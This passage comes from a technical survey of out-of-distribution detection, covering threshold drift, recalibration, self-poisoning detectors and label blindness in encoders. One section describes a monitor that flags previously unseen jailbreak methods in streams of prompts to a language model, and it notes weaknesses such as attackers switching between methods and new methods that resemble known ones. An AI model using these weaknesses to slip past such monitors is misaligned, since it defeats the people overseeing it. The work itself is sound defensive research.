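Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for a 5% false-flag rate is then 1.645. If drift raises all benign scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new mean, and the detector flags 12.6% of benign inputs. The same drift increases the false-flag rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A rate of 1% becomes 3.4%, and a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, nearly five times as high.

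Half a standard deviation is a small fraction of the average for a score with many features. For the Mahalanobis score with 2,048 Gaussian features, it is 1.6%, so if the variance of the features grows by 1.6% in every direction, the false-flag rate rises from 5% to about 13%.

Drift can also lower the scores. If benign scores fall by half a standard deviation, the false-flag rate drops to 1.6%, which an operator may take for an improvement. But outlier scores may have fallen too, and the detector would then miss more outliers without any visible sign of trouble.

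The conformal guarantee doesn't hold when the data drift, because the calibration inputs and the later ones are no longer exchangeable. Ward and colleagues warn of this for their robot monitor and list likely causes, including changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Ho and colleagues give the same warning for their inspection robot.

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, measured the effect on a synthetic-speech detector. They fitted Mahalanobis scores to four layers of WavLM, a frozen self-supervised speech encoder, using 2,580 genuine recordings. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the average score on other genuine recordings, aiming to flag 1% of genuine speech. On a later collection with different source material and compressed audio, the detector flagged 20.2% of genuine speech. In the normal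 example, scores would have to rise by about one and a half standard deviations to produce this increase.

### Calibrating on changes known to be harmless

The most direct remedy is to put examples of harmless changes into the calibration set. This raises the threshold for every input, so the detector misses more outliers. Suppose clear images have scores with a mean of 0, foggy ones a mean of 2 and outliers a mean of 3, all normal with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1.645, the detector misses 9% of outliers but flags 64% of foggy images. Limiting false flags on foggy images to 5% requires a threshold of 3.645, at which the detector misses 74% of outliers.

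Modelling each known source separately can avoid much of this problem, because an input then counts as normal only if it looks normal for at least one source. Ho and colleagues use one model for successful gauge readings and another for known failures. Their robot treats a video as OOD only if its score under each model exceeds that model's threshold.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give harmful answers. Its detector looks for attack methods that are new to the developers. Prompts from known methods, though not harmless, count as tolerable because the developers already know how to defend against them.

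For each known method $k$, the detector fits a mean and a covariance to the model's internal features, reduced to at most 32 dimensions. Each new prompt gets a Mahalanobis score and a conformal p-value $p_k$ for every method. The detector averages $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts for each method, then takes the smallest average across methods. It raises an alarm if this minimum stays at or above the threshold for three steps in a row.

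Taking the minimum matters because a prompt from one known method usually looks very unusual when scored against another. Suppose there are two known methods, and the recent prompts have p-values of about 0.5 for one and 0.001 for the other. The averages are 0.7 and 6.9, and the minimum of 0.7 correctly indicates a known method. Prompts from a new method might have p-values of 0.01 and 0.001, which give a minimum of 4.6.

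If an attacker switches between two known methods and five of the last ten prompts come from each, both averages in the example are about 3.8, so neither method explains the whole window. Qian and colleagues therefore test candidate thresholds on both steady and switching streams. They choose the lowest threshold that raises an alarm in at most 1% of the steady streams and 5% of the switching ones. The earlier method stops affecting the decision 12 prompts after a switch.

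In tests with eleven attack methods and four language models, the detector raised no false alarms in 1,835 steady streams and raised false alarms in 0.6% of switching streams. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, with no more false alarms. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the new method was from the most similar known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods. A longer list of known methods therefore gives a new method more chances to resemble one on the list.

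The limits of 1% and 5% hold for the validation streams. As Qian and colleagues note, they do not guarantee the same rates for the whole population of such streams, and they do not cover a known method that itself drifts.

### Recalibrating on recent inputs

When the change is unforeseen, the easiest remedy is to reset the threshold from recent inputs. For a 1% false-flag rate, one could take the 99th percentile of the latest scores. But recent inputs may include outliers. If 10% are outliers and they all score above every benign input, the new threshold falls among the outliers, and the detector flags only a tenth of them.

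Niekurzak and colleagues compared this rule with a more robust one. It measures how far the original threshold lay above the median benign score, in units based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median. It then places the new threshold the same number of units above the median of the recent scores, with the units recalculated from those scores. A minority of extreme scores has little effect on the median or the MAD. If benign scores are normally distributed and 10% of recent scores are extreme outliers, the threshold would rise from 2.3 standard deviations to about 2.8. The detector would then flag fewer inputs than intended but still catch outliers with very high scores. The rule assumes that drift moves or stretches the benign distribution without changing its shape.

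In their experiments, the median rule worked well with up to 10% synthetic speech as long as the recordings resembled the original ones. It failed on the later collection, where the recalibrated detector caught almost no synthetic speech at low false-flag rates. The shift had also damaged the ranking, which no choice of threshold can fix. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false flags and misses are equally common, had risen from 8.5% to 22.1%.

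### When a detector learns from its own flags

Some detectors also update the score itself. One design keeps a dictionary of suspected outliers, adds the most suspicious few per cent of every batch, and raises the score of any new input that resembles an entry. Another keeps a bank of normal examples and adds the inputs that look most normal. Neither uses labels, so both add inputs without checking that they were classified correctly.

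*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses how this goes wrong. Outliers often arrive in bursts separated by long stretches of only benign inputs. During these stretches, the detector still adds its quota to the dictionary, and every addition is a mistake. These entries raise the scores of similar benign inputs, which makes further mistakes more likely.

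Let $\rho$ be the share of dictionary entries that are really benign, and $q(\rho)$ the expected share of the next additions that are. If $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$ with $b < 1$, the dictionary settles where the two shares are equal:

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

When $b$ is below 1, the long-run share of wrong dictionary entries is $a/(1-b)$, capped at 100%. The constant $a$ is the share of mistakes with a clean dictionary, and $b$ measures how strongly old mistakes produce new ones, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. With $a$ = 0.05 and $b$ = 0.5, 10% of the entries end up wrong. If $b$ is 1 or more, every entry ends up wrong, however small $a$ is. Over 96 combinations of encoder and data, Balachandran found values of about 0.05 for $a$ and 0.945 for $b$, which give a long-run share of about 91%.

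A slope so close to 1 is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it seems. A detector that adds 10% of a stream with 1% outliers will fill at least nine-tenths of its dictionary with benign inputs, even if it ranks every input correctly. If one pools streams with different shares of outliers, the share of mistakes in each stream's dictionary will follow the share among its new additions, with or without feedback. Balachandran accepts that the slope mainly reflects the rule of adding a fixed fraction.

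The harm to detection is clearer. In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, the dictionary lowered the AUROC by an average of 16 percentage points compared with leaving the same detector unchanged. In a repeat with new random seeds, the drop was 11 points. With the bank of normal examples, the AUROC fell by only about 3 points.

Balachandran also defines a critical contamination rate, the smallest share of outliers in the stream at which at least half of the dictionary is wrong in the long run. For bursty streams this rate is about 1%, and the prediction was within the allowed margin in all 96 settings. But 1% was also the lowest share tested, and the dictionary gets worse as outliers become rarer, until with no outliers every entry is a mistake. The result therefore shows that a 1% share of outliers is dangerous for such a detector, and gives no reason to think a lower share would be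 safe.

The proposed repair compares each candidate with a frozen reserve of in-distribution examples instead of with the dictionary, so old mistakes can't cause new ones, even if an attacker chooses the outliers. In the tested configuration, a candidate needs a p-value of about 0.006 or less to enter the dictionary. At most 11.1% of the entries were wrong in the main experiments, but the repaired dictionary didn't improve detection over the frozen score. For well-scaled features, the practical choice is therefore to keep the score fixed and adjust only the threshold.

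### A corrected quantile

Leaving the threshold unchanged as well did not work. When Balachandran set it on training data for a 10% false-flag rate, the detectors flagged 19.4% of new benign inputs. He attributes the excess to drift, but part of it probably comes from the fitting error described in the section on thresholds, because CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source and he scaled the features using only training data.

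His correction, called CDC, resets the threshold from recent inputs and allows for outliers among them. Let $\alpha$ be the target false-flag rate and $\pi$ the share of outliers in the recent inputs. The threshold is the quantile of the recent scores at level

$$1 - \alpha(1-\pi)$$

With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\pi$ = 5%, the detector flags the top 9.5% of recent inputs. In the worst case all of these are benign, and since 95% of the inputs are benign, the false-flag rate is 9.5/95 = 10%. If the top 9.5% includes all the outliers, the rate is only 4.5/95 = 4.7%. The 10% limit holds however the outliers score. Allowing for sampling error with a DKW margin lowers the share flagged. With 4,000 recent inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.2 points, so the detector would flag the top 7.3%.

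The share $\pi$ is unknown, so CDC estimates an upper limit for it from conformal p-values computed against the old reserve. If the reserve still represented the benign inputs, about half of their p-values would be above 0.5, and most outliers would have p-values below that. If only 45% of recent p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%, to which CDC adds another margin. Drift that raises benign scores lowers their p-values, so CDC counts some of this drift as outliers and overestimates $\pi$, which errs toward fewer false flags.

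The guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that the recent inputs are independent draws from one mixture of benign inputs and outliers, which bursts violate. A version of the proof covers bursts, but with bursts of 100 among 4,000 inputs its margin is about 40 points, far too large for a 10% target. The second is that the estimate of $\pi$, the share of outliers, is not too low. This holds if at least as many benign inputs have drifted below a p-value of 0.5 as there are outliers above 0.5. Drift that lowers benign scores, or many outliers that look familiar, can break this condition, and a user can't check it with unlabelled data. A user can avoid the estimate by fixing an upper limit for $\pi$ in advance, and the guarantee then holds as long as the true share of outliers stays below that limit.

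In 1,695 tests with material drift and at most 10% outliers, CDC's false-flag rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, below the 10% target. Bursty streams gave similar results even without the larger margin. Such a conservative setting catches fewer outliers, and the median catch rate was 67% of what a threshold set with labelled benign inputs achieved.

### Drift and outliers can look the same

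Some of that loss is unavoidable. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical unlabelled scores. In one, there are no outliers, but drift has caused more benign inputs to score high. In the other, the benign inputs have not changed, but a share $\pi$ of the stream is outliers whose scores are distributed like the top fraction $\alpha$ of benign scores. A method without labels has to choose the same threshold in both.

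With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\pi$ = 5%, the high-scoring region contains 14.5% of the stream in either situation. If all of it is benign, the detector may flag at most 10% of the stream. If the region contains outliers, the same threshold catches only 10/14.5 = 69% of them. In general, a method that keeps false flags at $\alpha$ under drift can catch at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of such outliers. The limit is 92% when 1% of the stream consists of outliers and 53% when 10% does. It applies to this worst case, and outliers that score far above the benign inputs are easier to catch.

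Checking a random sample of recent inputs by hand would distinguish the two situations. The sample must include unflagged inputs, because flagged inputs alone provide little information about the benign majority. Once someone has confirmed enough of the sampled inputs as benign, the conformal rule can use them as a new calibration set, which stays valid until the source changes again.

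## Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar to the features

If an encoder gives an angry face and a calm face the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them, even after recalibration or a change of distance. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) call this failure label blindness and argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that training without labels makes it likely.

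### What the training task leaves out

Suppose a collection of photographs shows four people, each with one of two expressions, and all eight combinations are equally common. An encoder learns to identify the person. Recording the person in its features takes two bits of information, and recording the expression takes a third, which doesn't help with the task. If training also penalises every bit in the features, the best encoder drops the expression, so two photographs of the same person get the same features even if the expressions differ.

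The theorem puts this in terms of mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and it is zero if the two are independent. Let an input $x$ consist of two independent parts, $x_1$ (the person) and $x_2$ (the expression), and let the answer $y$ to the training task depend only on $x_1$. The features $z$ must be sufficient, which means that they keep everything in $x$ that helps to predict $y$. Training then looks for the sufficient features with the lowest information-bottleneck loss:

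$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The term $I(x;z)$ penalizes all the information the features contain about the input, $I(z;y)$ rewards information about the answer, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Under these conditions, the best features satisfy $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so they contain no information about the expression.

Yang, Yu and Desell prove this by comparing features that depend on $x_1$ alone, on $x_2$ alone and on both, but there is also a shorter proof.

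1. All sufficient features hold the same information about the answer, namely $H(y)$, the number of bits needed to record it. Their losses can therefore differ only in $I(x;z)$.
2. Because $x$ determines $y$, this term splits into $I(x;z) = H(y) + I(x;z \mid y)$. The last part is whatever the features reveal about the input beyond the answer.
3. That part can't be negative, and it is zero if the features are simply the answer itself. The loss is therefore lowest when it is zero.
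4. The features then reveal nothing about $x$ beyond $y$. Since $y$ depends only on $x_1$, it reveals nothing about $x_2$, and neither do the features.

Choosing the training images by expression, for example by including only happy and neutral faces, doesn't avoid the problem if person and expression are independent. The choice then doesn't change the mix of people, and expression is still useless to the encoder. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the features hold no information about any expression, including those left out, and that detection is therefore certain to fail.

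This last step relies on an unstated assumption, that the encoder treats a new expression as it treats the familiar ones. Without it, failure is not certain. The loss depends only on the training images, which include no angry faces. An encoder could therefore ignore the difference between happy and neutral faces, as the theorem requires, and still give an angry face an unusual feature vector without raising the loss. The assumption is plausible for a network that has learned to ignore mouths and eyebrows, but it is a claim about how networks generalise, and only experiments can settle it. The theorem does establish that nothing in the training pushes the encoder to record differences in expression.

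### When the features hold a little information

Real training tasks are rarely fully independent of the labels a user cares about, so the features may hold some information about them. Fano's inequality limits what anyone can do with it. If $c$ is a label with $K$ possible values and $P_e$ is the chance of guessing it wrongly from the features, then

$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (K-1) \;\ge\; H(c) - I(z;c)$$

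where $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With seven equally common expressions, $H(c)$ is 2.81 bits. Features that hold one bit about the expression lead to errors on at least 34% of faces. With a tenth of a bit, the minimum is 71%, not much better than the 86% of blind guessing.

A detector only has to decide whether the expression is familiar, not name it. This leaves two possible answers, so the second term on the left disappears. If half of the inputs are OOD and the features contain 0.1 bits of information about which ones, at least 32% of the decisions will be wrong. With 0.01 bits, at least 44% will be wrong. Yang, Yu and Desell call this condition approximate label blindness.

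Features can hold plenty of information that a distance score doesn't use, so a poor AUROC doesn't prove that the information is missing from them.

### Holding out classes from one data set

Yang, Yu and Desell introduced the adjacent OOD benchmark to test for label blindness. It randomly splits the classes of a single data set into two groups. The model trains on one group, and the other is treated as OOD. The unfamiliar images share their subject, style and source with the training images. In a data set of facial expressions, the same face may even appear in both groups.

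The three data sets contain about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, about 16,000 photographs of 196 kinds of car (differing by make, model and year), and 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. Each experiment held out 25% of the classes and trained the SimCLR, rotation and labelled networks on the remaining, in-distribution classes. Each was repeated three times with different splits. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC and then the miss rate at 5% false flags, both in per cent.

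| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD's score, SimCLR features | 55.0 / 95.1 | 52.7 / 93.7 | 64.4 / 89.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, SimCLR features | 52.0 / 95.0 | 52.5 / 94.0 | 61.1 / 91.6 |
| SSD's score, rotation features | 46.6 / 95.7 | 50.7 / 95.0 | 50.7 / 94.9 |
| Reconstruction by a diffusion model | 54.7 / 94.2 | 53.8 / 93.9 | 52.9 / 94.4 |
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 70.8 / 88.2 | 69.2 / 88.8 | 78.8 / 81.1 |

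Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and misses 95% of unfamiliar inputs. On faces, SSD's score can't be distinguished from guessing, because its AUROC varied by 4.5 points between repeats. On food, it is clearly better than guessing but still misses nearly 90% of unfamiliar dishes.

In this experiment, labels help with adjacent inputs, adding 14 to 17 points of AUROC, but the labelled classifier is also a weak detector. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar faces, it catches 12% of the unfamiliar expressions.

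The rotation results fit the theorem best. A program picks the angle at random, and an encoder can predict it from the position of the eyes and chin, whatever the expression. SimCLR fits less well because its task is to match two views of the same photograph, and both show the same expression, which can therefore help identify the match. Expression is necessary only when a batch contains two very similar photographs that differ in expression. In a batch of different people, the face, hair and background are probably enough. Yang, Yu and Desell also mapped which parts of a face most affected a SimCLR encoder's features, and in their example the regions around the mouth and eyebrows had little effect.

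Another possible explanation for the results on cars is the small training split. It has only about 6,100 images, or three per feature for a 2,048-feature encoder, so the covariance estimate must be poor. That can't fully explain the results, because the nearest-neighbour score needs no covariance and did no better. But training on so few images may also have produced a weak encoder whose features contain little information of any kind. A small classifier trained to identify the car or the expression from the frozen features would show more directly what they contain.

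None of this would have shown up on ordinary benchmarks. When the same researchers used CIFAR-10 pictures as the OOD inputs, the nearest-neighbour score on SimCLR features reached AUROCs of 99.7% with faces as the training data, 98.1% with cars and 99.8% with food.

### How far the objection reaches

The theorem depends on strict independence, and where that fails, label-free detection can work. An aeroplane and a dog, for example, differ in many of the ways that also help to match two crops of a photograph. With classes held out from CIFAR-10, SSD's score on SimCLR features had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the classifier trained with labels. When 5% of familiar pictures were wrongly flagged, SSD missed 69.1% of the unfamiliar ones and the classifier missed 73.0%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 70.2% for SSD and 78.3% for the classifier. Yang, Yu and Desell accept that an unlabelled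 method should do well when its training task is closely related to the labels.

It also depends on strong compression. The loss in the theorem penalizes every bit of information the features keep, whereas SimCLR's loss has no such term, and part of it spreads the features out. Real encoders keep more than the minimum. For example, SimCLR's features still recorded almost perfectly whether an image contained added noise, even though its task rewards ignoring alterations. Yang, Yu and Desell rely on earlier work that describes deep networks as information bottlenecks, but that work supports only a tendency to compress, and the theorem requires the maximum possible compression.

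Adjacent inputs don't always matter in practice. If someone only wants to know whether a scan shows any disease, it does no harm for the detector to accept a new disease as familiar, as long as the system still reports a disease. A collection of Second World War aircraft will never include a type introduced later. Where only near or far OOD inputs are likely, the good benchmark results still apply.

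Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that no system can rule out unfamiliar labels, because any finite random sample might miss a label. The proof is sound but gives little idea of how often that happens. If 1% of all images have a certain label, the chance that 1,000 random images contain none is about 1 in 23,000. Their practical argument is stronger, because nobody can collect data from the future. A data set of diseases assembled today is certain to lack those that appear later, and some of these will look much like diseases already in it.

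### Do frozen encoders answer the objection?

The theorem concerns an encoder trained on a task that needs only part of the input. A frozen encoder trained on hundreds of millions of varied images has to distinguish far more things, so it should record more differences. But it still compresses its input, and Yang, Yu and Desell cite an older theorem showing that if any information is lost, there is some label the features can no longer predict. Testing is needed to find out whether this applies to a given label.

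The strong results of Barkley and colleagues don't show whether the scores can detect unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. None of their image tests holds out car models or facial expressions from a single fine-grained set, and they leave harder shifts to future work.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They used 11 narrow data sets, including satellite images, tissue samples, butterflies and playing cards, held out a third of the classes in each, and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives average miss rates, in per cent, at a 5% false-flag rate, with the nearest-neighbour score in each row. The averages exclude the rock data set because it contained extreme outliers.

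| Features | Held-out classes | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on the data set | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 as a filter, then the classifier | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The frozen encoder recognised images of another kind almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.6%, but it missed four in five images from the held-out classes. Its AUROC on those classes was 65.1%, which is better than guessing, so its features carried some information about them. On tissue samples it missed 89.3%, but labels barely helped there, since the best detector that used labels in the comparison still missed 81.7%.

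The fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, recognised new classes somewhat better but missed a quarter of the images from entirely different sources. Yang, Kar and colleagues explain this with the same kind of theorem as before. If every training image is an X-ray, that fact doesn't help tell the diseases apart, so training with labels discards it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The argument has the same gap, because the loss doesn't constrain what the network does with an image that isn't an X-ray. The researchers also concede that full compression may not occur in practice, and that their experiments don't measure how much information the features hold.

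The detectors were then run in sequence. The first flagged any image whose distance from the training data in DINOv2's features was above the 99th percentile, and the second checked the rest using the classifier's features. This reduced misses on other kinds of image to 2.5% but didn't change misses on held-out classes.

This test is also limited because it used the smallest DINOv2 encoder and a single Euclidean score, and earlier results on near OOD inputs improved greatly with encoder size. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger encoder in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, though with scores that use class labels. Their OOD images come from ImageNet's validation set. Other researchers had rechecked all 50,000 images in the set and failed to match 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and kept the 655 that clearly show something outside the classes,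 such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

The best of 21 scores on features from DINOv3's 6.7-billion-parameter encoder missed 64.4% of these images. With another strong network, EVA02, the best score missed 65.0%, compared with 16.9% of the images in NINCO, a set collected from elsewhere. With only 655 images, these figures could be off by almost 4 points, far less than the gap between the two sets.

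The set is difficult partly because every image in it had already misled a human labeller. A deeper problem is that the images come from the same source as the training data, which presumably contains similar mistakes and may well include other small fish labelled as electric rays. If OOD means coming from a different source, these images are in-distribution. They are OOD only by their labels, and a detector that measures resemblance to the training data perfectly should accept many of them.

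Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested encoders trained to match images with text. One of these, SigLIP 2, can compare an image with the ImageNet class names and with a second list of names for things outside those classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the ImageNet names, and a low share flags the image. Without a second list, the best score missed 71.8% of the OOD images. The miss rate was 51.3% with a list of about 20 similar things for each class, written by a language model, and 6.0% with the correct names of the 522 things in the OOD images.

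No real detector could have the correct names in advance, but the result shows that the features held nearly all the information needed. The ordinary scores failed because they measured the wrong thing. This evidence comes from encoders trained with captions, which work much like labels, so it may not hold for self-supervised encoders. In the experiments of Yang, Yu and Desell, a detector based on captions reached AUROCs of 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, better than the classifier trained with labels, but only 44.2% on faces. Its training captions often named car models and dishes, but pictures captioned "angry" often showed no face.

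### Is distance the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a distance score shows whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, while a user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. They say the answers can differ and that no small change to the score will fix this.

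Their argument is mainly about classifiers trained with labels. In one example, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Nothing in that task separates dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 53.7%. They call such features indistinguishable. To measure the problem on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images and treated its error rate as the lowest that any score could achieve. For the largest DINOv2 encoder, that error rate was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new objects.

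The 5% is a useful estimate of how often the features fail to distinguish OOD inputs from training data, but "minimum" is too strong because another score might do better. For example, if the OOD features have the same mean as the training features but twice the spread, a linear classifier can't separate them. A Mahalanobis distance can, because it is not a linear function of the features.

Irrelevant features are another source of error. Even if an encoder records a difference, variation in hundreds of other directions can hide it, as in the earlier simulation with 2,000 features. The exact Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of only about 76% there, whereas a detector given the direction of the shift would make almost no errors.

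Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers by choosing the number of principal directions that worked best for each OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs, so choosing the directions well requires knowing what kind of outlier to expect. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only training data to remove irrelevant variation, helped little or not at all on the two vision transformers.

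The argument about irrelevant features applies fully to SSD because it doesn't depend on how the encoder was trained. Any distance has to weight the feature directions, and in-distribution data alone can't show which weights suit an unknown outlier. The argument about indistinguishable features also applies, but the cause is different. A self-supervised encoder may lose a difference because its training task doesn't need it, which is another case of label blindness. The dog example doesn't apply as it stands, because the differences between cats and dogs are useful to an encoder that has to tell individual photographs apart.

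A third part of their case concerns scores based on a classifier's uncertainty, which can be high for a familiar photograph that shows several objects and low for a striped pattern that belongs to no class. This part doesn't apply to SSD, because SSD doesn't compute class probabilities.

### Why a better density model may not help

If distance is the wrong measure, an alternative is to model the probability density $p(x)$ of the training data. This approach failed early on with house numbers, and Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of $p(x)$ would not measure how likely an input is to be OOD. That probability depends on the ratio of OOD to in-distribution density, as in the earlier cost rule, and $p(x)$ is only the in-distribution density.

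In one example, the training data and the outliers both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, but the training data have a mean of 0 and the outliers have a mean of 2. An exact model of the training data flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A very bad model, with its mean far below 0, scores larger numbers as more unusual, so it detects these outliers better, with an AUROC of 92.1%.

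This shows that density is not the best score for a known kind of outlier. It is weaker evidence against density when the kind of outlier is unknown. If the outliers had a mean of −2, the exact model would still reach 85.5%, while the bad model would fall to 7.9%.

Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, as the Mahalanobis score for labelled data does. They then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the score into a Euclidean distance. As they did this, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved even though the fit to the training data steadily worsened. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

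Densities also depend on how the data are described. Suppose a set of squares has sides spread evenly between 1 and 3. All sizes are equally dense when measured by side, but when measured by area, the largest squares have only a third of the density of the smallest, so they look more unusual. The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the description. Stretching or mixing the features linearly doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance either, but a non-linear change, such as dividing each vector by its length, can alter how it ranks inputs.

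Typicality, the idea behind ReSCOPED, judges an input by whether it resembles an ordinary sample, not by its density. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property one checks. With 2,048 Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the centre has an untypical length, as explained earlier, but a typical average, because the average of a sample's values is almost always close to 0. A point whose values are all 1 has a typical length, but its average is 45 standard deviations too high.

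They conclude that a detector should model a coarse description of the input that keeps the differences the user cares about and ideally nothing else. If the training data has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 equally common breeds and the cats to 10, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will assign any particular dog 1/100 the probability of any particular cat. That detail is useless for detecting other animals but necessary for detecting rare breeds, and unlabelled data can't show which of these the user wants.

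Labels can supply the missing information. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that a small number of labels might be enough, but say that nobody yet knows how many adjacent OOD detection requires. Examples of outliers can also supply it, but they may not generalise. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
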